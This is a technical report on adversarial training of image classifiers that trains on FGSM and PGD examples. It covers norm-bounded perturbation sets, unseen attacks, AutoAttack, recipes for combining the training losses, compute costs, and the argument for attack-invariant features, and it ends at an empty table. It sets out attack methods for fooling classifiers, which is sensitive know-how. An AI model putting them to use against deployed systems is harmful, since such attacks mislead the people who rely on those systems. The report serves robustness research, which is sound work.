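# Joint adversarial training on FGSM and PGD examples: the case for attack-invariant features, and its limits

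## FGSM, PGD and what counts as an unseen attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change is often too faint for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each colour value in a panda photograph by 0.007, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the result a gibbon.

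The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while the network is still learning and trains it to label them correctly. Most of those examples come from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small ones. Some defences train on both at once, on the reasoning that whatever survives two attacks must be a stable feature of the class, so a network relying on such features should also withstand unseen attacks. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as an unseen attack, and researchers have used this and similar phrases to mean quite different things.

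All of this concerns changes to an input after training has finished. Attackers can also corrupt the training data. This is a separate problem because a network hardened against small input changes may still carry a backdoor from its training data, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning.

### How large is a slight change

"Slightly" needs a number. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 values, and researchers usually scale each to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker's change is then a list δ of 3,072 numbers to add to the image, and there are three usual ways to measure its size:

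$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, the l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the l1 norm is the total amount of change summed over all values. A norm and a limit together define a perturbation set, which contains all the changes an attacker may make. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) lists the customary limits for CIFAR-10, which are 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. Image files store colour in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight levels up or down. The altered image must also be legal, with no value below 0 or above 1, so the attacker is restricted to the overlap between the norm's ball (all points within the limit) and the box of legal images.

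A limit of this kind is a modelling choice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left leaves it looking the same to a person, but the pixel values along sharp edges change so much that the shifted image falls far outside all three sets. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a norm ball describes what one attacker may do and doesn't fully describe what people see as similar.

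### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training down as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In this formula, x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data distribution D. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation in S that most increases this network's loss on x. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

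The formula does not specify an attack algorithm. If the inner maximum is small enough for some input, the loss is small at every point of the set, and no procedure can find an adversarial example there. Mądry and colleagues present this as the main attraction of the approach, because the guarantee covers the whole set rather than a list of known attacks.

In practice the guarantee is weaker, because the trainer can only approximate the maximum for a deep network. Training lowers the loss at the point the attack algorithm returns. If the set contains a worse point, training does not target it, and a different search may find it later. The trainer makes a second approximation by updating the weights as though the attacked input were fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses and exact maxima, but neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this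 and rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

Adversarial training depends a good deal on how well the attack searches for damaging perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mixture of the losses on clean inputs and FGSM examples, using MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.25. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They then replaced FGSM in training with random noise within the same limit. The error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2% when they randomly added or subtracted the full limit at each pixel, and 90.4% with uniform noise, because random noise is a very poor way to find damaging perturbations.

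### One step or many

FGSM rests on a simplification: close to the clean image, treat the loss as a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that each entry of g tells how fast the loss rises as that one value rises. On the straight-line picture a change δ adds the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ to the loss. With every entry of δ confined between −ε and ε, the attacker can treat each value separately, and the best choice is to push it the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

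$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

FGSM needs only one gradient computation. The formula also shows that invisible changes do so much harm because their small effects across many input values add up. In the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the number of input values times the average size of a gradient entry, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 96 times the average entry. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, where the model's score is linear in the input. For a deep network, it finds the worst case of the linear approximation.

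PGD drops the assumption that one gradient will serve for the whole set. (The name says descent because it descends on the negative of the loss; the attacker is climbing.) The update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

and it runs as follows.

1. Random start. The attacker begins at a random point of the set around the clean image. Different starts can end at different points. Mądry and colleagues use one start per image per pass through the data, since the next pass brings a fresh one anyway.
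2. Gradient step. The attacker computes the gradient at the current point, not at the clean image, and moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection. If the step has left the set, the operation Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. For the l-infinity norm this means cutting off each entry at ±ε, and at 0 and 1. For l2 it means shrinking a change that has grown too long.
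4. The attacker repeats the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.

The form of the step depends on the norm. Under l2, the attacker moves along the gradient, scaled to the step length. Croce and Hein show that under l1, the steepest step would change only the value with the largest gradient if the box constraint were ignored, but the constraint forces the step to spread over several values.

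The step size and the number of steps together limit how much of the allowed set the search can cross. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2/255 inside a limit of 8/255. The cube is 16/255 wide, so a run can travel most of the way from one face to the opposite one. Some attacks called PGD cannot cross as much of it. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) used 20 steps of 0.01 on MNIST at limits up to 0.30. At the 0.30 limit, the cube is 0.60 wide, but no pixel can move more than 0.2 from its starting value.

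A case with a single input value shows how the two procedures come apart. Let the attacker shift that value by d, with d between −0.3 and 0.3, and let the loss be

$$L(d)=1+d-5d^2$$

At d = 0, the clean loss is 1.00 and the slope is 1, so the loss appears to rise as d increases. FGSM follows that slope in a single step to d = 0.3. The loss there is 1 + 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.85, which is lower than the clean loss, so the attack has made the input easier for the model.

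For simplicity, we start PGD at d = 0 and use steps of 0.05. It moves to 0.05, where the slope is still 0.5, and then to 0.1, where the slope is zero. It stops there with a loss of 1.05, the true maximum over the set. A random start changes only the number of steps here. From d = −0.3, PGD takes eight steps to reach 0.1.

If the model errs whenever the loss exceeds 1.02, an evaluator who ran only FGSM would record this input as robust, even though the set FGSM searched contains an adversarial example at d = 0.1.

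Small changes to the example show when FGSM is good enough. With a limit of 0.1, FGSM lands exactly on the peak, and its loss falls below the clean loss only when the limit exceeds 0.2. If the loss is instead a straight line, 1 + d, PGD takes six steps to reach 0.3, the point FGSM reaches in one step. A seventh step would go to 0.35, but projection returns it to 0.3. PGD can also miss the peak on the original loss. With steps of 0.04, it reaches 0.08, overshoots to 0.12, and then alternates between those two points forever at a loss of 1.048. The fixed step size is the first fault that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, find in standard PGD.

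Real networks follow the same pattern. On the undefended MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues, accuracy at a limit of 0.02 was 97.67% under FGSM and 97.58% under PGD. At 0.15, it was 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, with the same limit for both attacks. The ten-point gap comes from images for which an adversarial example existed but FGSM's single step missed it. Networks trained on FGSM examples alone can learn to resist FGSM while remaining vulnerable to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

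### Three kinds of unseen attack

The attack algorithm and the perturbation set are separate choices. FGSM and PGD, run with the same norm and limit, search the same set. FGSM returns a corner of the L∞ cube (apart from values at the edge of the legal range), and PGD could in principle reach the same point. Training on both therefore exposes the network to different points of that set, in different proportions, but to no kind of change that PGD training alone would have ruled out. Whether that helps is still an open question, but the shared set already limits what "unseen" can mean without further argument.

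An attack can be new in three ways to a network trained on FGSM and PGD examples at 8/255 in l-infinity. It can use a new search procedure within the same perturbation set. It can allow a larger perturbation, say 16/255. Or it can make another kind of change, such as a perturbation bounded in a different norm, a rotation, a pasted patch or a blur. In this report, the first is an unseen attack algorithm, and the other two are unseen perturbation sets.

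Papers differ on what counts as an unseen attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, count an attack as unforeseen if the designer of the defence did not know of it and it leaves the true label of the image intact. A new algorithm could meet this definition. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, instead compare the set of image changes allowed at test time with the set used in training. The attacker is foreseen if the test-time set lies inside the one used in training, whatever algorithm he runs, and unforeseen if the test-time set strictly contains it. They adopted this rule partly because some earlier work had claimed robustness to "unforeseen" attacks after training on a perceptual set so broad that it already contained many of the changes used in the tests.

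Dai and colleagues' rule is clearer, but it has two complications. A network is protected against a foreseen attack only if its loss is low over the whole set of allowed perturbations, which PGD training only approximates. Also, two norms often define sets that don't contain each other, and the rule classes this case as neither foreseen nor unforeseen unless the target is the union of both sets.

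A larger limit is the simplest case to reason about. The larger set of allowed perturbations contains the smaller one, so true worst-case performance can only stay level or get worse, and training did not cover the added region. The drop can be abrupt. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) reports that MNIST networks trained on PGD examples at 0.3 had an error of 1.7% at that limit and 100% at 0.4. These figures exclude inputs on which the network had low confidence, so they are not directly comparable with ordinary robust accuracy, but Mądry and colleagues also saw a sharp drop on MNIST shortly past the training limit. The test becomes meaningless if the limit is too large, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

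For another kind of change, arithmetic on CIFAR-10 shows how little the usual sets have in common.

| Change to the 3,072 values | l-infinity (limit 0.031) | l2 (limit 0.5) | l1 (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031, allowed | 1.74, too large | 96.4, too large |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5, too large | 0.5, allowed | 0.5, allowed |
| Twelve values by 1 | 1, too large | 3.46, too large | 12, allowed |
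| 250 values by 8/255 | 0.031, allowed | 0.496, allowed | 7.8, allowed |

An l2 attack can use its whole limit of 0.5 on a single value, changing it by about 16 times what the l-infinity limit permits. An l-infinity attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 moves the image √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 in l2 distance, about three and a half times the l2 limit. The sets of permitted changes overlap, as the last row shows, but training on one leaves large parts of the others uncovered. Training on several norms together has its own trade-offs.

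Rotations and patches are even less like the training attacks. When a rotation moves a black edge over a white background, some pixel values change by the full range from 0 to 1, about 32 times the l-infinity limit, in a pattern that no norm describes. Kang and colleagues built attacks of this broader kind, in which the attacker adjusts simulated fog, the direction and brightness of snowflakes, or a smooth warping of the image.

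### Hard cases

PGD with more steps than in training hardly counts as new, because it is the same algorithm run for longer over the same set of allowed perturbations. The extra steps do make the attack stronger. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% robust accuracy under the 7-step PGD used in its training and 45.8% under 20 steps. They also used the same kind of search to maximize a different loss function, which is an unseen algorithm in the mild sense.

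AutoAttack is a stronger case. It is the test suite that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020 so that nobody would have to tune attacks by hand for each new defence, and it has four parts:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. APGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It starts with steps twice the limit, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
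- APGD aimed at specific wrong classes, nine of them in turn, with a loss built from ratios of the network's scores. Very confident networks can push the gradient of the cross-entropy loss down to zero in computer arithmetic, and a ratio does not have that problem.
- FAB, again aimed at nine classes, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. It counts as a success only if that change is within the limit.
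- Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if it survives all four of its attacks. Each attack searches the perturbation set the evaluator specifies. For a network trained on l-infinity perturbations and tested at the same limit, AutoAttack is therefore unseen only as an algorithm, and only partly, because APGD is so close to PGD. AutoAttack can also run in l2, so its name alone isn't enough to determine in what sense it is unseen.

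Croce and Hein's results are the best reason to take unseen attack algorithms seriously. They tested 49 published models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap was more than ten points for 13 of the models. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the attack that used cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under the attack that used the ratio loss. On another, FAB failed on every correctly classified image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

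Plain PGD training came out much better. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, down from an earlier figure of 47.04%. They had run PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss than PGD does. The three-point drop is decent support for the conjecture on their own kind of model, but no support for it on defences that use gradient masking, which makes PGD fail by depriving the attacker of useful gradients although adversarial examples still exist.

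Black-box transfer attacks differ in what the attacker knows, which is separate from both the set of allowed perturbations and the attack algorithm. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, call an attack white-box if the attacker has the network's weights and gradients, and black-box if the attacker can only feed it inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an example on a different network and tries it on the target. If the example stays within the perturbation limit used in training, this is at most an unseen algorithm, and usually a weak one. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 7-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when it used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when it ran on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it ran on a copy with no adversarial training. Transferred examples are therefore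 a much easier test of a defence than white-box PGD.

An attack can also search only part of the perturbation set named in its label. Earlier l1 versions of PGD projected first onto the l1 ball and then onto the box of legal images. Croce and Hein proved that this shortcut can produce smaller perturbations than the l1 budget allows, leaving parts of the set out of reach, and they showed that earlier work had overestimated l1 robustness. Their corrected attack is a new algorithm for the same set, though its results could be mistaken for those of a harder set.

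The JPEG attack of Kang and colleagues is the reverse, because it uses a familiar algorithm to search an unfamiliar set of changes. It runs PGD with an l-infinity limit on the frequency coefficients that JPEG uses to encode an image, not on the pixels. It therefore belongs with the other kinds of change.

Blur and ordinary noise are hard to count as unseen attacks because often nobody searches for the version that does the most damage. Stutz and colleagues list such corruptions among their "unseen" tests, but classifying images correctly under one fixed blur is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a search over all blurs up to some strength. A light blur on a smooth image may even change no pixel value by more than 8/255. The blurred image then lies inside the l-infinity set, and a network with low loss over the whole set would already handle it.

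FGSM and PGD search the same set of perturbations only if they use the same norm and budget. If a training recipe runs FGSM at 16/255 and PGD at 8/255, the FGSM examples come from a larger set. A test at 12/255 is then within the training limits, although the network has trained only on single-step examples above 8/255. If the recipe runs FGSM in l-infinity and PGD in l2, it trains on two norms, and any gain against l2 attacks can be explained by the l2 training examples without invoking attack-invariant features.

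## How the two attacks are combined in training

A developer who trains on both FGSM and PGD examples has to decide how the two losses enter the weight update. For a training image x, let ℓ_F be the loss on its FGSM example and ℓ_P the loss on its PGD example. The two basic choices are to average them or to keep only the larger:

$$J_{\text{avg}}=\tfrac12(\ell_F+\ell_P)\qquad\qquad J_{\max}=\max(\ell_F,\ \ell_P)$$

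Both formulas come from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, who wanted one network to withstand several kinds of change, such as l-infinity noise, l1 noise and small rotations. For every training image, they made one adversarial example of each kind, then trained either on all of them or on the one with the highest loss. Their examples came from different perturbation sets, whereas joint training on FGSM and PGD usually takes both examples from the same set, so the formulas have a rather different effect.

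### The recipes

In the pseudocode below, F(x) and P(x) run FGSM and PGD against the network's current weights, and L is the loss on the result.

```
for each batch of images x:
    compute the loss by ONE of these rules:
      average        mean of (L(F(x)) + L(P(x))) / 2
      with clean     mean of (L(x) + L(F(x)) + L(P(x))) / 3
      larger         mean of max(L(F(x)), L(P(x)))
      half-batches   mean of L(F(x)) on one half, L(P(x)) on the other
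      random choice  toss a coin: mean of L(F(x)) or mean of L(P(x))
      schedule       mean of (1-w)*L(F(x)) + w*L(P(x)), w rising from 0 to 1
    take one gradient step on the weights to reduce that loss
```

If each image is equally likely to get either attack, half-batches and random choice have the same expected loss as the average. They need less computation because each image goes through only one attack, but this also makes them noisier. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) describes a random-choice method that picks among l1, l2 and l-infinity examples. The method is meant to save training time, according to *Parameter-Saving Adversarial Training* (2023).

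Most published recipes of these forms mix norms, or mix clean images with one attack, but *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* (2020) generates examples with both FGSM and PGD during its meta-learning phase, when the system learns how to train. It weights the clean loss by α and the adversarial loss by 1 − α. A paper that lists both attacks under "training" may not have combined them. In *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained one set of networks with FGSM and another with PGD, so their results are about two separate defences.

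### Adding clean images

Including clean images in training helps maintain accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) adds the clean and PGD losses with equal weight, and reports that this mixture performs better than solving the min-max problem literally.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave the most detailed early recipe for a mixed batch. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with this loss:

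$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}}L(x_i)+\lambda\sum_{\text{adversarial}}L(x_i^{adv})\Big)$$

Here m is the batch size, k is the number of adversarial images in the batch, and λ is the weight of each adversarial image relative to a clean one. They used m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, so half the images were adversarial but they made up only 23% of the total weight (4.8 of 20.8). Each adversarial image replaced its clean original, so no photograph appeared twice in a batch.

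Two other choices in that recipe matter for joint training. Kurakin and colleagues put clean and adversarial images in the same batch because they used batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the whole batch. Some later methods normalise the two kinds of input separately. Kurakin and colleagues also drew a new perturbation limit between 0 and 16 colour levels for each image, after finding that a network trained at one fixed size became robust only to that size.

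Their adversarial images all came from one-step attacks. They also tried training on multi-step examples but found no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

### From weak attacks to strong ones

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) describe the schedule most fully in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*. They write PGD(k) for PGD with k steps of size ε/k, starting at the clean image. PGD(0) is then the clean image, and PGD(1) is FGSM. Training moves through these levels in order of increasing k.

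1. The network trains on clean images, which Cai and colleagues call lesson 0.
2. After each pass through the data, the trainer measures the share of validation images that the network classifies correctly at every strength from 0 up to the current one.
3. If that share has not risen for ten passes, the trainer restores the best weights so far and raises the number of steps by one.
4. Training ends after the lesson at the strength the developer chose as the maximum.

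This schedule shortened training considerably but did not increase robustness. Cai and colleagues attributed this to forgetting: once training moved on to stronger attacks, the network began to misclassify examples from weaker ones. They addressed it with batch mixing, which fills each batch with equal shares of examples from every attack strength reached so far. In lesson 7, one eighth of the batch is clean, one eighth is FGSM, and six eighths are PGD with two to seven steps. Joint training on FGSM and PGD(7) would keep two of those eight groups.

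Batch mixing is the closest thing to a published argument for keeping one-step examples in the batch. But its effect is hard to isolate in the final results of Cai and colleagues, because their network also rounded every pixel value to 4 bits before classifying the image. This rounding reduces the number of levels from 256 to 16 and removes many small perturbations.

Stopping PGD early also produces weaker examples. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) uses a method usually called *friendly adversarial training*, which ends the search a set number of steps after the network first misclassifies the image. In one of the paper's tests, full 20-step PGD examples of different classes became badly mixed in a network's seventh layer. Examples from searches stopped at the first error stayed largely separate, which makes them easier to fit. The survey *Recent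 Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that both this method and the curriculum of Cai and colleagues adjust attack strength by practical rules, without a quantitative criterion.

### The Various Attacks recipe

*Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?* (Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues, 2025) combines a curriculum with many attack algorithms in a framework called Various Attacks. The framework ranks attacks by the average loss each produces on a set of clean images, then trains in phases, using progressively stronger groups of attacks. Within a phase, the attacks rotate through the image classes so that each attack is applied to every class for at least one pass through the data.

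The last assignment in a phase pairs strong attacks with vulnerable classes. The trainer sorts the classes by their average loss across all attacks. Starting with the most vulnerable class, it then assigns each one the remaining attack that is most effective against it. Khamaiseh and colleagues compute these pairings before training starts, but the attacks themselves still run during training.

The paper's pseudocode chooses one attack based on the network's predictions for a batch, then applies it to the whole batch. This is hard to reconcile with assigning attacks to classes. With the usual shuffling, a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images has about 13 from each class, so most of them receive an attack meant for another class.

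For CIFAR-10, they trained a WideResNet-34, a common network in this field, for 100 passes through the data, including 15 of warm-up. For CIFAR-100, they used 110 passes, including 25 of warm-up. Anyone repeating the work would have to guess at some of the other details. The settings describe a learning rate that decays late in training, but the ablation study reports that a cyclic schedule worked best and was used in the final runs. The paper does not list the final set of attacks.

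FGSM is probably not on that missing list. In an ablation on CIFAR-100, adding FGSM to the training attacks lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and Khamaiseh and colleagues say they kept only attacks that helped. Their results are therefore evidence about rotating among several attacks, possibly with different perturbation limits, and offer little support for training on FGSM and PGD together.

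### Examples made once in advance

All these methods rerun the attacks as the weights change. It takes less compute to run FGSM and PGD once against an already trained network, store the results, and train a new network on them as extra labelled images.

Storing the examples instead of regenerating them saves a lot of computation. With 10-step PGD, making both examples takes 11 gradient computations per image, and training on them takes two more on each pass through the data. Over 100 passes, that comes to 211 computations per image with a stored set, against 1,300 if the examples are regenerated on every pass.

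Stored adversarial examples soon lose their effect as training changes the network's weights. Take a classifier with two inputs and a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive score means the correct class. With weights (1, −1), the most damaging change within a limit of ε per input is (−ε, +ε), which lowers the score by 2ε. If training then moves the weights to (1, 1), the stored change shifts the score by −ε + ε = 0. A fresh FGSM example would use (−ε, −ε) and lower the score by 2ε again.

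A stored set of adversarial examples acts as a transfer attack on the new network. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues withstood transfer attacks far better than PGD on its own gradients, so stored examples are weak attacks on a network that has already gained some robustness. Because the stored examples never change, the network can also fit them individually, and the perturbations that most increase its loss may be different ones.

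### What the combined loss measures

Let M be the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set around an image. If FGSM and PGD use the same norm and limit, both of their examples lie in that set, so neither loss can exceed M:

$$\tfrac12(\ell_F+\ell_P)\ \le\ \max(\ell_F,\ \ell_P)\ \le\ M$$

Suppose PGD finds the exact worst point, so that ℓ_P = M. The larger of the two losses is then always M, and training on it is ordinary adversarial training. The FGSM example has no effect at all. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) observes that the "max" and "avg" strategies both reduce to standard adversarial training when there is only one perturbation model. For the average, that depends on every attack solving the same maximisation equally well, and FGSM generally solves it worse. With an exact PGD the average becomes

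$$J_{\text{avg}}=M-\tfrac12(M-\ell_F)$$

which falls short of the worst case by half of whatever FGSM missed. If an image has an FGSM loss of 0.9 and a PGD loss of 2.1, the average is 1.5 and the maximum is 2.1.

This can change which network training produces. Suppose another setting of the weights gives the same image an FGSM loss of 1.5 and a PGD loss of 1.7. Its average is 1.6, so averaging favours the first setting, although the second has the lower worst-case loss. The first setting gives less protection at the worst point in exchange for a larger reduction in loss at a point that a competent attacker would not choose.

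There is also a bound in the other direction. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is never negative, so ℓ_P cannot be more than twice the average. With an exact PGD this gives

$$M\ \le\ 2J_{\text{avg}}$$

and a network that drives the average to zero drives the worst case to zero as well. With equal shares for clean, FGSM and PGD examples, the factor is three. These bounds are reassuring only when the loss is very small. In the example, an average of 1.5 guarantees only that the worst case is no higher than 3.0.

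Evidence from training on several norms weakly supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) found that a min-max strategy slightly outperformed averaging in that setting.

### What FGSM examples could still add

In practice, PGD only approximates the worst-case perturbation, which leaves some room for FGSM to help. It might do so by supplying corner points. FGSM normally pushes every pixel to the edge of the allowed range, which a short PGD run may not do. In the 7-step PGD that Mądry and colleagues used for training, a pixel can move at most 14/255 from its random start, but the range is 16/255 wide. If the loss is linear, the best point is a corner. FGSM reaches that corner exactly, while PGD falls short on any pixel that starts in the eighth of the range farthest from its best value. The gain is small, because the shortfall averages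 only about 1.6% of the perturbation limit per pixel, and an eighth PGD step would remove it.

An FGSM example can also act as an extra restart, because it starts from the clean image and takes one step long enough to pass over small bumps in the loss. Suppose again that an attacker can shift a single input value by up to 0.3. The loss is 1.0 at zero, 1.1 at 0.1, 0.9 at 0.2, and 1.3 at 0.3, with straight lines between those points, and it only decreases to the left of zero. FGSM follows the upward slope at zero and lands on 0.3, the true maximum. PGD from zero with steps of 0.04 reaches 0.08 and then alternates between 0.08 and 0.12, with a loss of at most 1.08. To reach the maximum, it would have needed a random start above 0.2, which happens one time in six.

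For networks trained on PGD, the FGSM example presumably rarely has a higher loss than the PGD example, since Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starts ended at very similar losses. When it does, the "larger" rule trains on the FGSM example alone, while the average gives it half the weight.

A neater solution would include FGSM's long step in the PGD search. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* does something comparable for several norms, combining them in a single PGD attack that returns one perturbation. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes this attack as taking the worst case over all the norms at each step. When FGSM and PGD both use l-infinity, they move in the same signed direction from any given point, so the combined attack would only have to choose the step length. APGD, the variant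 of PGD in AutoAttack, already starts with long steps and shortens them.

The last possible benefit is variety in attack strength, which Cai and colleagues wanted in order to reduce forgetting. PGD can provide this too, because stopping it early gives weaker examples with no extra computation. *Learning to Learn from Mistakes* itself argues that enough PGD iterations should protect against any perturbation within the limit, which leaves FGSM with no obvious role.

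That reasoning still needs testing, because attacks that share a norm are not interchangeable in training. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) shows that training on l2 PGD can raise accuracy against one attack while lowering it against another with the same norm. Adding FGSM examples could therefore change which attacks of the same norm a network is weak against, for better or worse.

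### The cost and the fair rival

Almost all the computation in adversarial training goes into forward-backward passes, which compute the loss and then its gradient. Each attack step takes one pass, and so does each example in the weight update. With 10-step PGD from a random start, the number of passes per image is as follows.

| Recipe | Making the examples | Updating the weights | Total passes |
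|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Average of FGSM and PGD | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Average with clean images | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Larger of the two | 11 | 1, plus a forward pass to compare | 12, plus a forward pass |
| Half-batches or random choice | 5.5 on average | 1 | 6.5 on average |

The average thus takes 18% more compute than PGD-only training with the same number of steps. Because FGSM takes only one step, this increase is modest compared with that of Tramèr and Boneh's schemes, whose compute grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types. But a developer could use the two extra passes for PGD instead, so the fair comparison for joint training with 10-step PGD is PGD-only training with 12 steps, which also takes 13 passes.

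If PGD starts at the clean image, as in the curriculum of Cai and colleagues, its first gradient is the one FGSM needs. The trainer can compute it once, which reduces joint training to 12 passes per image, the same as PGD-only training with 11 steps. Half-batches take 6.5 passes per image, so the comparison at similar compute is PGD-only training with 5 or 6 steps. A half-batch recipe that only matched 10-step PGD would still save substantial computation. Batch mixing takes less computation for the same reason. In lesson 7 it averages 4.5 passes per image, while training only on PGD(7) takes 8.

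Even with equal computation, the averaged recipe trains on two altered copies of each image, while PGD-only training uses one. To test whether this matters, a second control would train on both the final point of a 10-step PGD run and an early point from the same run, for 12 passes in all. If that did as well as adding FGSM, the benefit would come from having a second, weaker example rather than from using two different attacks.

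## The argument that training on both attacks yields attack-invariant features

People can recognise a face with an expression they have never seen on it, which cognitive scientists attribute to the brain's ability to pick out the features that stay the same across expressions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, applied this idea to adversarial examples. They argue that because an attacker has to keep the change too small to notice, the image must still contain whatever people use to recognise the object. A network that relied on the same information, which they call attack-invariant features, should be able to ignore the changes made by attacks it was not trained on. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, make the same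 argument using animals. Someone who knows cats and tigers can place a lynx in the cat family by its whiskers, ears and facial contours.

Both papers add loss terms that enforce invariance directly. Plain joint training has no such term, so the argument has to get from correct answers on FGSM and PGD examples to invariant features by reasoning alone. It needs four premises:

1. FGSM and PGD both leave the class content of an image intact.
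2. Each attack leaves its own trace, in the image or in the network's features.
3. A network that classifies both kinds of example correctly relies on the content they share, since the trace of one attack is no help with the other.
4. Features that stay the same across these two attacks also stay the same across other attacks.

The strongest reason to accept the argument is that one rule covering both attacks is simpler than two separate rules, so a network may well learn the single rule first.

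The comparison with faces is imperfect, though, because an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation from the network's own weights, while a smile doesn't depend on who is looking at it. When training makes the network ignore one pattern, the attacker's next perturbation exploits whatever the network uses instead. People also learn faces from a huge range of expressions, while FGSM and PGD with the same perturbation limit are similar attacks that differ mainly in strength.

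### Whether the class survives the attack

At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, it is reasonable to assume that both attacks leave an image's true class unchanged, but this becomes doubtful not far above that limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, another valid ImageNet class, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

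On MNIST, where researchers customarily use a limit of 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change alters the true class of an image but not the network's answer. If f is the network and O gives the label that people would choose, such an example x* satisfies

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

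and people must still see some valid class in x*, not just a smudge. An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse.

Tramèr and colleagues made these images by taking a test digit, finding the closest digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and altering the first towards the second within the limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attempt counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

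| How the image was made | Success at limit 0.3 | Success at limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
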